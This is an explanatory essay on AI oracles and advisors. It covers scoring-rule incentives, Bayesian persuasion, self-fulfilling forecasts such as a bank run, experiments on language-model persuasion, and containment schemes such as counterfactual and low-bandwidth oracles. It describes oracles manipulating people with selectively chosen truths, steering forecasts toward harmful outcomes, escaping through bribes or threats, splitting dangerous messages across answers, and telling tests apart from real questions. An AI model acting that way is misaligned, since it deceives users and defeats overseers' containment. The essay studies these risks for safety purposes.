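The same limits apply to each expert when there are several, any of whom might know something that overturns what the others have said. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert can be allowed to bet against the client's project, since someone who profits if the project fails has a reason to give advice that makes it fail. The client can't simply pay experts for how far their reports change her mind, so an expert with nothing useful to add may still earn money.

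The limits are less strict if one expert has no influence on the decision. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the client always follows the first expert when that expert knows the best action, and pays that expert in proportion to the utility she gets. She can then use an ordinary Brier score to pay the second expert for forecasting the results of that action. This gets her the detailed forecast she couldn't get from the first expert, though she still needs a measure of utility to pay the first expert.

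*Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more forecasters compete for payments that add up to zero. In the simplest case, each of two forecasters receives the other's Brier penalty minus their own. The client is "optimistic", meaning that she judges each option only by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it and picks the option that looks best. The paper proves that this combination is quasi-strictly proper. In every equilibrium (a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own), each report alone would lead the client to the best option.

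Suppose both forecasters know the true chances and both report 0 for A. The client picks B, and on average neither forecaster gains. If one of them switched to 0.6, the client would pick A, and that forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.24 compared with the rival's 0.6, a gain of 0.36. Each forecaster therefore has a reason to stop lying. Steering the client to a predictable project no longer benefits a forecaster, because it helps the rival just as much.

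This payment doesn't measure what the client values, though she still uses her preferences to pick an option. How well it works depends heavily on the forecasters having similar information. Suppose both forecasters correctly give wind a chance of 2/5, but one sincerely and wrongly gives solar 2/3 while the other correctly gives it 1/3. An optimistic client will then invest in solar, although wind has the better chance.

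### From paid experts to trained systems

If a client always follows a single advisor's recommendations, paying that advisor correctly requires a measure of what the client values. Paying for a forecast that nobody acts on requires only a record of what happened. This supports part of Muehlhauser's claim that advisors need an account of human values, but the requirement is much weaker than his. The client has to be able to score the outcome she gets, but she doesn't need a formal theory that covers every subject.

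Paying an advisor based on an incomplete measure can still reward harmful advice. If the river town paid an advisor in shares that reflected only building costs and flood damage, the advisor would earn the most by recommending the channel. An advisor who knew about the tannery would lose money by mentioning it.

All these results, except the one for the ordinary Brier score, concern decisions in which the expert cares only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who also care what the client does. Its remedy, as Chen and colleagues explain, is to compensate the expert for decisions the expert dislikes, enough that the expert no longer minds which one the client makes. The client would need some idea of what the expert wants, which may be hard to find out when the expert is an AI system.

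Researchers have begun to apply scoring rules to learning programs. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. They rewarded the programs with strictly proper decision scoring rules, and the programs learned to solve the problem. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) uses the theory of proper scoring rules to study, among other things, whether AI systems are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

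Today's language models learn differently from these simulated programs. Their developers first train them to predict the next word of existing text, with a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct word. This penalty is also a strictly proper rule, and the text is already fixed, so the case for honesty still applies fairly well. Later stages often use people's ratings of answers, which are neither a Brier score nor a share in how the advice turns out.

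A trained system also might not try to maximise its score. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data. It could learn to report its probabilities truthfully or to give whatever report earns the best expected score. Both behaviours produce the same answers in training, because the oracle's reports can't change the past. Once people act on the answers, a truthful oracle would still report 0.6 for project A, while a score-maximising one might report 0.

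Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the truthful habit, because it is simpler. Both habits require the oracle to work out the probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that brings no benefit in training. They don't claim this argument is conclusive.

Their argument is weaker if the developer keeps training the system on decisions that clients made with its help. Whenever a low forecast for A leads a client to choose B, the system's penalty is smaller on average, so training could favour low forecasts for uncertain projects even if the system never aimed at a better score. The developer could leave those decisions out of the training data, but they are the best record of how the system's advice turned out.

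## How true answers can steer people

A system has a stake in the outcome if it chooses its answers partly for their effects. The expert who reported 0 for a promising project, so that the client would pick a more predictable one, had such a stake and lied because of it. An informant can also steer people without lying, by choosing which true things to tell them. A forecaster can sometimes do so by choosing between two forecasts, either of which would prove accurate if people heard it.

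### Whether an oracle needs a stake

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle needs goals to find good answers at all. He added that a machine pursuing good answers also has reason to pursue whatever helps it find them, such as more information, better methods and improvements to its own code. He compared this with natural selection, which shaped our ancestors only for leaving descendants. It produced more humans, but those humans had drives of their own and have altered much of the Earth's land. He expected a powerful search for answers to have large side effects too.

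The obvious fix is to give the oracle a second goal of affecting the world only through its answers, but Yudkowsky replied that no physical machine can do this. Even the gravity of a spinning hard drive can move things outside the room by the width of a neutron. Whatever the machine did, it would break a goal that forbids every effect, so that goal couldn't guide its choices. The goal would have to forbid only the effects that matter, and somebody would have to specify which ones those are.

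He also asked whether the oracle considers the consequences of its answers. If it doesn't, it won't warn the river town about its wells. If it does, and chooses its answers accordingly, it has a stake in what the town does, and the town has to hope that the oracle cares about the same things the town does.

A later commenter objected that a machine can do one job well because it can't do anything else. A toaster makes toast without having toast as a goal. Google's search engine is far more complicated, but it is still a special-purpose system, not a general problem-solver given the goal of searching. On this view, a machine that answers questions has subtasks but no subgoals, so there is no reason to expect it to try to acquire more computers.

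Both sides are partly right. Suppose two programs each generate a million candidate answers about how high the river will rise. One keeps the candidate that best fits the river records. The other keeps the candidate that would lead the council to spend the most on flood defences. Each program picks one answer out of a million, so each is a strong search in Yudkowsky's sense, but only the second picks its answer for its effect on the council's spending. His argument shows that a good oracle must select its answers very carefully, but not that it must select them for their effects.

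A developer could still accidentally give the system a stake in the effects of its answers, by rewarding answers that users like or by training it on outcomes that its answers influenced. The developer might then try to limit the damage by forbidding the system from giving false answers.

### The prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much an informant can achieve under such a ban, and illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants a just verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

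The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to question and which tests to order. He must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

If he doesn't investigate at all, the judge sees a 30% chance of guilt and acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a cruder investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three innocent defendants in every seven. For 100 defendants, the results are:

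| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The chance of guilt after an incriminating result comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict, so the prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases. He can't do better, because the judge convicts only if at least half of the people with that result are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty.

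The judge knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but she can't improve on her verdicts with the evidence she has. The investigation hasn't made her verdicts more accurate overall. She is right about 30 of the people she convicts and all 40 of those she acquits, and she would have been right in the same number of cases, 70, if she had acquitted everyone. A perfect investigation would have let her decide all 100 cases correctly.

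The prosecutor benefits because the verdict changes at a threshold. Suppose the court instead set a fine of $1,000 multiplied by the chance of guilt. Under the crude investigation, 60% of defendants would pay $500 and the rest nothing, for an average of $300. Without an investigation, everyone would pay $300. No honest investigation can change that average, because the judge's beliefs after it must average to the 30% she started with. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow say the prosecutor may gain as long as the judge's action isn't linear in her beliefs. Many decisions that people bring to an AI have a threshold because they are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the patient takes the drug or the town digs the channel.

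A court's conviction rate alone isn't enough to tell how much prosecutors have steered the court. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) imagines a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all steered as hard as they could, only half of those convicted were guilty, so only 20% of all defendants were. But the same conviction rate is also consistent with much higher rates of guilt.

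The result depends on the prosecutor's ability to commit in advance to a rule for what he will report given the facts. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor instead publicly chooses how much he will privately find out, then reveals as much as suits him in statements the judge can verify. An AI system might fit either version fairly well, because it could follow the same rule in millions of conversations.

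Its users would be worse off than the judge, though, because they usually don't know the rule. The judge's verdicts can't be worse, on average, than they would have been without the evidence, because she allows for how the prosecutor obtained it. A council that treats a selection of facts as a fair sample has no such protection. Suppose a system with a stake in the channel truthfully tells the council that the channel would cost less than the levee and leave a smaller chance of flooding. If the system leaves out the chromium in the old tannery yard, the council digs the channel and poisons its wells. A system that had never considered the tannery might give the same answer, so the council couldn't tell from the answer whether the omission was deliberate.

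People can reduce this freedom by asking narrower questions. A complete answer picks one cell, so a truthful system that knows the answer to "Would the channel pollute the wells?" has no choice about which answer to give, whereas "What should we know about the channel?" lets it choose among many facts. The prosecutor's advantage came from deciding what to investigate, and a system that gives advice or sends messages unasked has a similar advantage. But people can only ask narrow questions about dangers they have already thought of.

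### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that returns only probabilities for future events can't leave out the tannery, because it has no list of facts to choose from. Muehlhauser's taxonomy nevertheless argued that a powerful enough predictor would behave as if it had a goal. The argument has four steps:

1. A predictor with enough data builds a detailed model of the world.
2. The world contains the predictor and the people who read its forecasts, so the model contains them too.
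3. Those people act on the forecasts, so the probability of an event can depend on what the predictor announces.
4. To be accurate, the predictor must therefore announce a probability that will still be right after people have heard it.

Muehlhauser concluded that the predictor would in effect select self-fulfilling forecasts, and so have an implicit goal that the world should match its forecasts. He found this surprising because, in theory, a predictor only applies Bayes' theorem on a huge scale and doesn't search through its possible outputs. One reader compared the result to the oracle in Greek myth, whose prophecy to Oedipus set off the events that fulfilled it.

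Other readers weren't convinced. One pointed to methods like Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They saw nothing in such a method that would favour forecasts that come true over forecasts that fail. Another thought a predictor couldn't model itself very faithfully, because the model would have to contain a model of the predictor, which would contain another, and so on, until the predictor had to simplify.

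A third reader argued that these loops show only that "predict accurately" is an incomplete instruction. When the right answer depends on the answer given, the designer has to add a rule for choosing one. One possible rule is to pick the forecast that will turn out most accurate. The reader suggested another rule, printing "LOOPY" whenever the result would vary too much with the forecast announced.

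This last objection seems right. A program that computes one probability from its data and prints it never compares the effects of different announcements. Its forecast could still cause a panic, but the program wouldn't have chosen the forecast because it would cause one. Muehlhauser's conclusion applies to a predictor that compares possible announcements by how accurate each would be once announced.

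### A bank run with two accurate forecasts

The argument is easier to assess with some notation. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let f(p) be the event's real probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate if

f(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with rain, f(p) is the same number for every p, and only that number is accurate. But f can have several fixed points or none. If people always do whatever makes the forecast come true, so that f(p) = p for every p, every announcement is accurate. If an event is certain whenever the forecaster announces less than 50% and impossible otherwise, no announcement is accurate. If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point.

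Suppose an AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. If the AI announces a probability below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the real chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to the bank and the chance is 98%. Two forecasts, 10% and 98%, are therefore fixed points, meaning that each is accurate if the AI announces it.

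The Brier penalty that an accurate forecaster should expect is q(1 − q), where q is the event's real probability. This gives:

- **Announcing 10%:** 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- **Announcing 98%:** 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

An AI that minimises its expected penalty will therefore announce 98%, and the bank will almost certainly fail. The forecast is accurate, because runs follow 98% of such announcements. But the AI chose it over a forecast that would probably have let the bank survive, because the failure was easier to predict.

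The AI in this example prefers outcomes it can predict well, whether or not they are disasters. If the chance of a run among calm depositors were 1%, the expected penalty for announcing that chance would be only 0.0099, and the AI would keep them calm. The effect on safety therefore depends on which outcomes are the most predictable. Rubi and Johannes worry that, since life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or a hostile AI controls them. An AI would need enormous influence to bring that about through forecasts alone, but it could cause an ordinary financial panic with much less. In their example, people trust an oracle's stock market forecasts so much that they buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction.

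An AI can also arrive at the bad forecast without preferring it. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains the bank forecaster on what happened at many similar banks. If it starts by announcing a 20% chance of a run, runs follow 10% of the time, so training moves the forecast down to 10%, where it stays. If it starts at 60%, runs follow 98% of the time, and the forecast settles at 98%. Training never compares these two stable forecasts, so it doesn't teach the AI to prefer either one, but starting at 60% still leads to runs at nearly all the banks.

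### Proper scoring rules when forecasts matter

The theory of scoring rules mostly sets aside cases where a forecast can influence the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They asked what an expert would report if the expert knew how each forecast would affect the event's probability and wanted the best expected score. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the expert would believe after announcing it.

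In the bank example above, the best-scoring forecast was at least accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is unusual. Their own example of a bank run uses a smoother formula:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An expert who announced 0.1 or 0.9 would expect a Brier penalty of 0.09. Announcing that a run was certain would make its real probability 94.6% and the expected penalty only 0.054, so the best-scoring forecast is both harmful and false.

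In a milder case, a forecaster can still lower its expected penalty by exaggerating. Suppose investors are partly influenced by forecasts about a start-up, so that its chance of finding funding is f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast. Raising the forecast by four points raises the real chance by one. The only accurate forecast is 70%, and its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the forecaster announces 71% instead, the real chance becomes 70.25%. The forecast is now slightly wrong, which adds less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty because Brier's rule squares the error, but the outcome is also slightly more certain, which reduces the penalty by about 0.001. Raising the forecast further keeps lowering the expected penalty until the forecast reaches 80%, when the real chance is 72.5% and the expected penalty is 0.205.

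Brier's rule isn't to blame. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one honest forecast exists and a different forecast scores better. They also show that if f varies smoothly and at random, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. (This result leaves out forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.)

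Under Brier's rule, the best-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no event differs from the real probability by at most half the steepest slope of f. Each point added to the start-up's forecast raises the real chance by a quarter of a point, so the gap can't exceed 12.5 points, and it was 7.5 points in the example. A forecaster whom hardly anyone listens to has little to gain from exaggerating, while an oracle that the whole financial system trusted would have much more.

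Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated versions of f. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the real probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These toy models used a linear f, so they give only a rough idea of how large the errors would be in practice.

For yes-or-no events, a client can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, provided she knows how steep f can be. Such rules are hard to use because the stakes vary enormously with the probability. The client might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3, but only a few cents when it is near 1/2. An AI trained on such a rule might forecast much worse near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the desired accuracy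 has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Even for yes-or-no events, these rules don't stop the AI from choosing between accurate forecasts. If f has several fixed points, the AI will announce a forecast very close to either the highest or the lowest, depending on the rule. The depositors would get an almost perfectly accurate forecast, but it could be the one that ruins their bank. Honesty and having no stake in the outcome are therefore separate requirements, and checking the accuracy of past forecasts tests only for honesty.

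Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, is more optimistic about a narrower case. Chan's model of yes-or-no forecasts also lets the client audit the expert, and a simple class of scoring rules discourages manipulation in this model. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Chan considers only particular forms of f, and a client may not know which form applies.

Another approach, suggested by the example of the retrained bank forecaster, is to adjust the forecast during training while treating the event's probability as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. The fixed point the forecaster reaches then depends on factors such as where it started, not on which fixed point scores best. This removes the reason to steer, but a bad starting point could still lead to a bad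 outcome for the depositors.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can test whether an AI with a stake in what people believe could change many minds. The largest so far concern political opinions, and their designers told the AI systems to persuade people. They therefore can't show that an ordinary assistant has such a stake, but they give some idea of what it could achieve if it did.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

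The researchers also varied how the models tried to persuade people. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

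One of the training methods selected the chatbot's replies for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's belief. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

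The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims from the conversations. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. But the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible explanation is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

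In June 2026 some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a human or an AI and weren't told which. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by providing information.

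The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

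| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

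The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on political opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a user may talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

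The results may also not hold in other settings, because the participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers in writing. A debater might do better face to face, as might a family doctor with her own patients.

Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. These are correlations, so they don't prove that banning false claims would make no difference to persuasion. But they suggest that an AI with plenty of true claims to choose from could persuade people about as well without false ones.

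The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version limited to the debaters' length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was then only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

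## Limiting the questions and the size and form of answers

Researchers who study oracles have proposed limits far stricter than a cap on length and speed. Some would restrict the questions people may ask. Others would let the system choose only from a short list of answers, or would accept an answer only if a simple program could check it.

### Questions that people could have answered themselves

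Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, described a protocol for confining a superintelligent AI while still getting some benefit from it. Under the protocol, people would ask only "safe questions", which he defined as questions a human could answer without the AI's help. A group of experts could review each question beforehand.

In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, which he thinks are equally likely to work and would each take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which one to try first. Suppose exactly one of them works. If the scientist tossed a coin, the cure would arrive after three or six years, or 4.5 on average. A truthful AI reduces this to three years, while a lying AI increases it to six, which is no worse than an unlucky coin toss. The AI only chooses between two options, so it has hardly any room to hide a message in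 its answer.

One critic couldn't see how anyone would construct such a question for a non-trivial case, since people who can find the answer themselves hardly need a superintelligence. But people might take a very long time to find it. Suppose the scientist has 1,000 possible cures, only one works, and the laboratory can test only one at a time, with each test taking three years. Finding the cure would take about 1,500 years on average, and a truthful answer would cut that to three.

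Yampolskiy argued that the AI would speed up progress without changing the outcome, but this does not hold here, because nobody would have kept testing for 1,500 years. The more time an answer saves, the harder it is to call the question safe on the grounds that people would have found the answer anyway. The definition also excludes all questions that people could never answer themselves, which are a large part of what they would want to ask a superintelligence.

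The same critic doubted that the rule would last. If an AI picked the right cure ten times in a row, people would have a strong reason to ask it something slightly broader, and a determined superintelligence could encourage them to relax the rule bit by bit.

### Asking the oracle whether a question is safe

Experts who can't tell whether a question is safe might be tempted to ask the AI whether it is. The idea came up in January 2012, when Armstrong's *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (2012) invited LessWrong readers to suggest questions.

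Some readers worried about what the oracle might do while working out an answer. One imagined that, when asked for 1 + 1, the oracle would use every available resource to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Another suggested adding "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy" to each question. Armstrong replied that 100 kWh is enough to reorganise a lot of the world, or to create a new entity that does the work and brings back the answer.

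A third reader proposed a "meta question", in which the user gives the oracle a list of questions and asks which it would answer first. One is "What is 1+1?", and the others ask whether the oracle will use more than a millisecond, a watt, a cubic foot of space and so on to answer any of the questions. The user goes ahead if the oracle says it would answer "What is 1+1?" first, and treats any other reply as a warning.

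Someone pointed out that either the oracle would answer 1 + 1 first or the meta question would already have caused a lot of trouble. The oracle has to process the meta question too, and nobody has shown that this is safe. The proposer agreed and added that the oracle might misread the grammar, so no question to a powerful oracle was safe until someone had verified that it understood the language.

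The same circularity arises if the oracle might be dishonest. Suppose the river town asks, "Is it safe to ask you how to stop the floods?" An honest oracle with a harmless plan will say yes, and so will a dishonest oracle with a harmful one, so the town can't learn from the answer which kind it has. Asking does help if the town already knows, by some means other than asking it, that the oracle is honest, because an honest oracle could warn that the true answer would help a poisoner.

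One reader suggested testing the oracle by mixing in questions with known answers. This is better than relying on the oracle's own assurance, but it works only as long as the oracle can't distinguish the tests from the other questions. The questions people can already answer are also usually easier than the ones they need an oracle for.

The computer scientist Wei Dai thought Armstrong had asked a bad question. Dai argued that the risk depends on the oracle's design, its goals, the background knowledge people give it, how they contain it, what they ask it, and what they do with the answers. A question that is safe in one setting could be unsafe in another, so no list of safe questions would be enough by itself.

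### An oracle that would do anything to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, limited the answers instead. They started with a deliberately pessimistic model. A person asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a set:

o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e

The oracle picks the output that earns it the most reward. One output, e, somehow leads people to release the oracle, and escaping earns the largest reward possible, so the oracle picks e.

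In the model, e is unspecified and might be a bribe or a threat. Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could manipulate people, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that it could. A design that is safe when e exists will also be safe when it doesn't.

There are two ways to stop an oracle from giving an answer that helps it escape. One is to remove the reward for such an answer. A **counterfactual oracle** does this by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answer. The other is to make such an answer unavailable. A **low-bandwidth oracle** has to choose from a list of answers that people fixed in advance and judged safe. It may still have an incentive to escape, but no answer on the list would let it. The most restricted version can answer only "yes" or "no".

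If a list is too restrictive, the designers could estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow any shorter message. This lets the oracle express far more, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate K for an AI much cleverer than they are.

The oracle also needs a reason to give a good answer. Suppose L is a list of m companies and people want to know whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward, where r is the company's eventual rank:

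reward = (m − r) / (m − 1)

With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. It collects the reward at the end of the week, which ends the episode. The oracle must care only about the current episode, because if it cared about later ones, it might give a series of answers that were each harmless but together had the same effect as e.

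People read the answer before the week is over, so investors' reactions can still make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. "Which of these compounds binds most strongly?" meets this condition because the answer doesn't affect how strongly they bind. For share prices, the list at least limits the damage, since the most the oracle can do is push up the price of the wrong company out of five.

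A low-bandwidth oracle can also give advice. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people ask an oracle which of several research projects to fund. They fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they can decide entirely by their own judgement. The oracle has then answered a question about what people ought to do, without anyone writing down a theory of value or even a formula. But because its reward depends on what the judges think at the end, it has a reason to pick a team that is good at impressing them.

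### Counting the bits

The amount an answer can convey is usually measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two possible messages, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so a choice from a list of n answers carries log₂ n bits.

| What the oracle may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| The name of one compound out of 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |
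| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | about 1,000 |

A short list protects people partly because it limits how well a hostile oracle can search for a disaster. Suppose the town has to choose one of four flood plans, each with a 1% chance of being disastrous. If the town picked at random, its risk would be 1%. An oracle that knew everything and wanted a disaster could succeed only if at least one of the four plans was disastrous, and the chance of that is at most 4%. In general, an oracle choosing from a list of n answers can make the risk at most n times that of a random choice, assuming the answer affects the town only through the plan it picks. With a million plans on the list, this limit is too high to offer any protection.

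The limit has to cover the whole series of answers, because twenty one-bit answers can carry as much information as one 20-bit answer. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits, and 1,000 yes-or-no answers could spell out a sequence of 500 letters, though no single answer would look suspicious to an expert reviewer.

Using several oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. The designers ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half comes from the safe list L, but the combination comes from a much larger set, L × L, that nobody has checked. If neither oracle gets its reward until both have answered, each could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from the escape.

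The designers can avoid this if they can check the first half separately. A drug company could sort 1,024 compounds into 32 groups of 32 and ask the first oracle which group contains the strongest binder. Its chemists would test a mixture from each group, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking a second oracle to name a compound within that group. Many questions don't divide this neatly. For example, it's hard to test half of a recommendation about whom to marry.

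If each oracle has no goals beyond its current answer, people can ask as many questions as they like. But a developer who isn't sure of that has to count the bits across every question, user and copy of the system. A popular service would use up a 20-bit allowance almost immediately.

### A thousand dollars for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions to ask either a counterfactual or a low-bandwidth oracle. He admitted in the announcement, *Contest*, that making oracles safe in these ways limits their use, since people can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean.

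It also gave an example of what might still be possible. Suppose there are a million AI safety projects and nobody knows which to fund. The oracle names team A, the funder picks team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if A looks better than B after a year. This would be very useful, but choosing one project from a million conveys about 20 bits, as many as the twenty yes-or-no answers. Somebody would also have to judge in advance that all million projects were safe to fund.

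Entrants found the format difficult. One submitted questions for the low-bandwidth oracle, such as which global risk people neglect or which question they should ask to create safe AI, and limited some of the answers to 100 words. Another reader replied that none of these would work, because a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of answers to choose from. Even a 100-word limit allows vastly more messages than any group of people could check.

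*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* followed in June 2020. Wei Dai and a reader called William_S shared the $350 prize for the best low-bandwidth question, Wei Dai for an idea on predicting crime and William_S for suggesting that the oracle critique plans. Wei Dai also won $350 for his questions to the counterfactual oracle, and five other people shared the remaining $300.

Critiquing plans seems the more promising of the two low-bandwidth winners. If the oracle predicts which district will have the most crime, the police may send more officers there and record more crime as a result. A critique is easier to check. The river town could number the 50 steps of its plan for the channel and ask which is most likely to cause serious harm. The answer carries less than six bits, but "step 31" might lead an engineer to test the soil in the tannery yard. If the soil is clean, the town has lost only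 a few days. But the town couldn't conclude that the other 49 steps were safe, because a hostile oracle could point to a harmless one.

A reader won $150, the largest of the smaller prizes, for finding a flaw in using several oracles that predict overlapping periods. If people later write down what a second oracle has told them, the first oracle's prediction may include it. A hostile AI decades from now could therefore pass messages back towards the present through a chain of oracles.

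The same reader thought that low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear, and one course of action on the oracle's list would stop it. If the hostile AI won, it could give the oracle the maximum reward, so the oracle would have a reason to recommend a different course. The choice between items on the list could therefore matter enormously, even if each item were harmless in itself.

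### Answers that anyone can check

A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post wrote that people need to be able to check an oracle's answer, even if they needed the AI to find it. Some answers are easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, even if they don't trust the person or machine that supplied it.

Another reader suggested asking for proofs that a machine could check. Each step in such a proof is small enough for a fairly simple program to check against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians often write these proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose. The main reason to want them from a powerful AI, given in *Provably safe systems* (2023), is that people can validate a proof whether or not the system that produced it shares their goals.

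The same approach works for many practical questions. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* considers yes-or-no questions in the class NP, where every true "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Is there a route through these 40 towns shorter than 900 kilometres?", the certificate is the route, and the computer checks it by adding up the distances.

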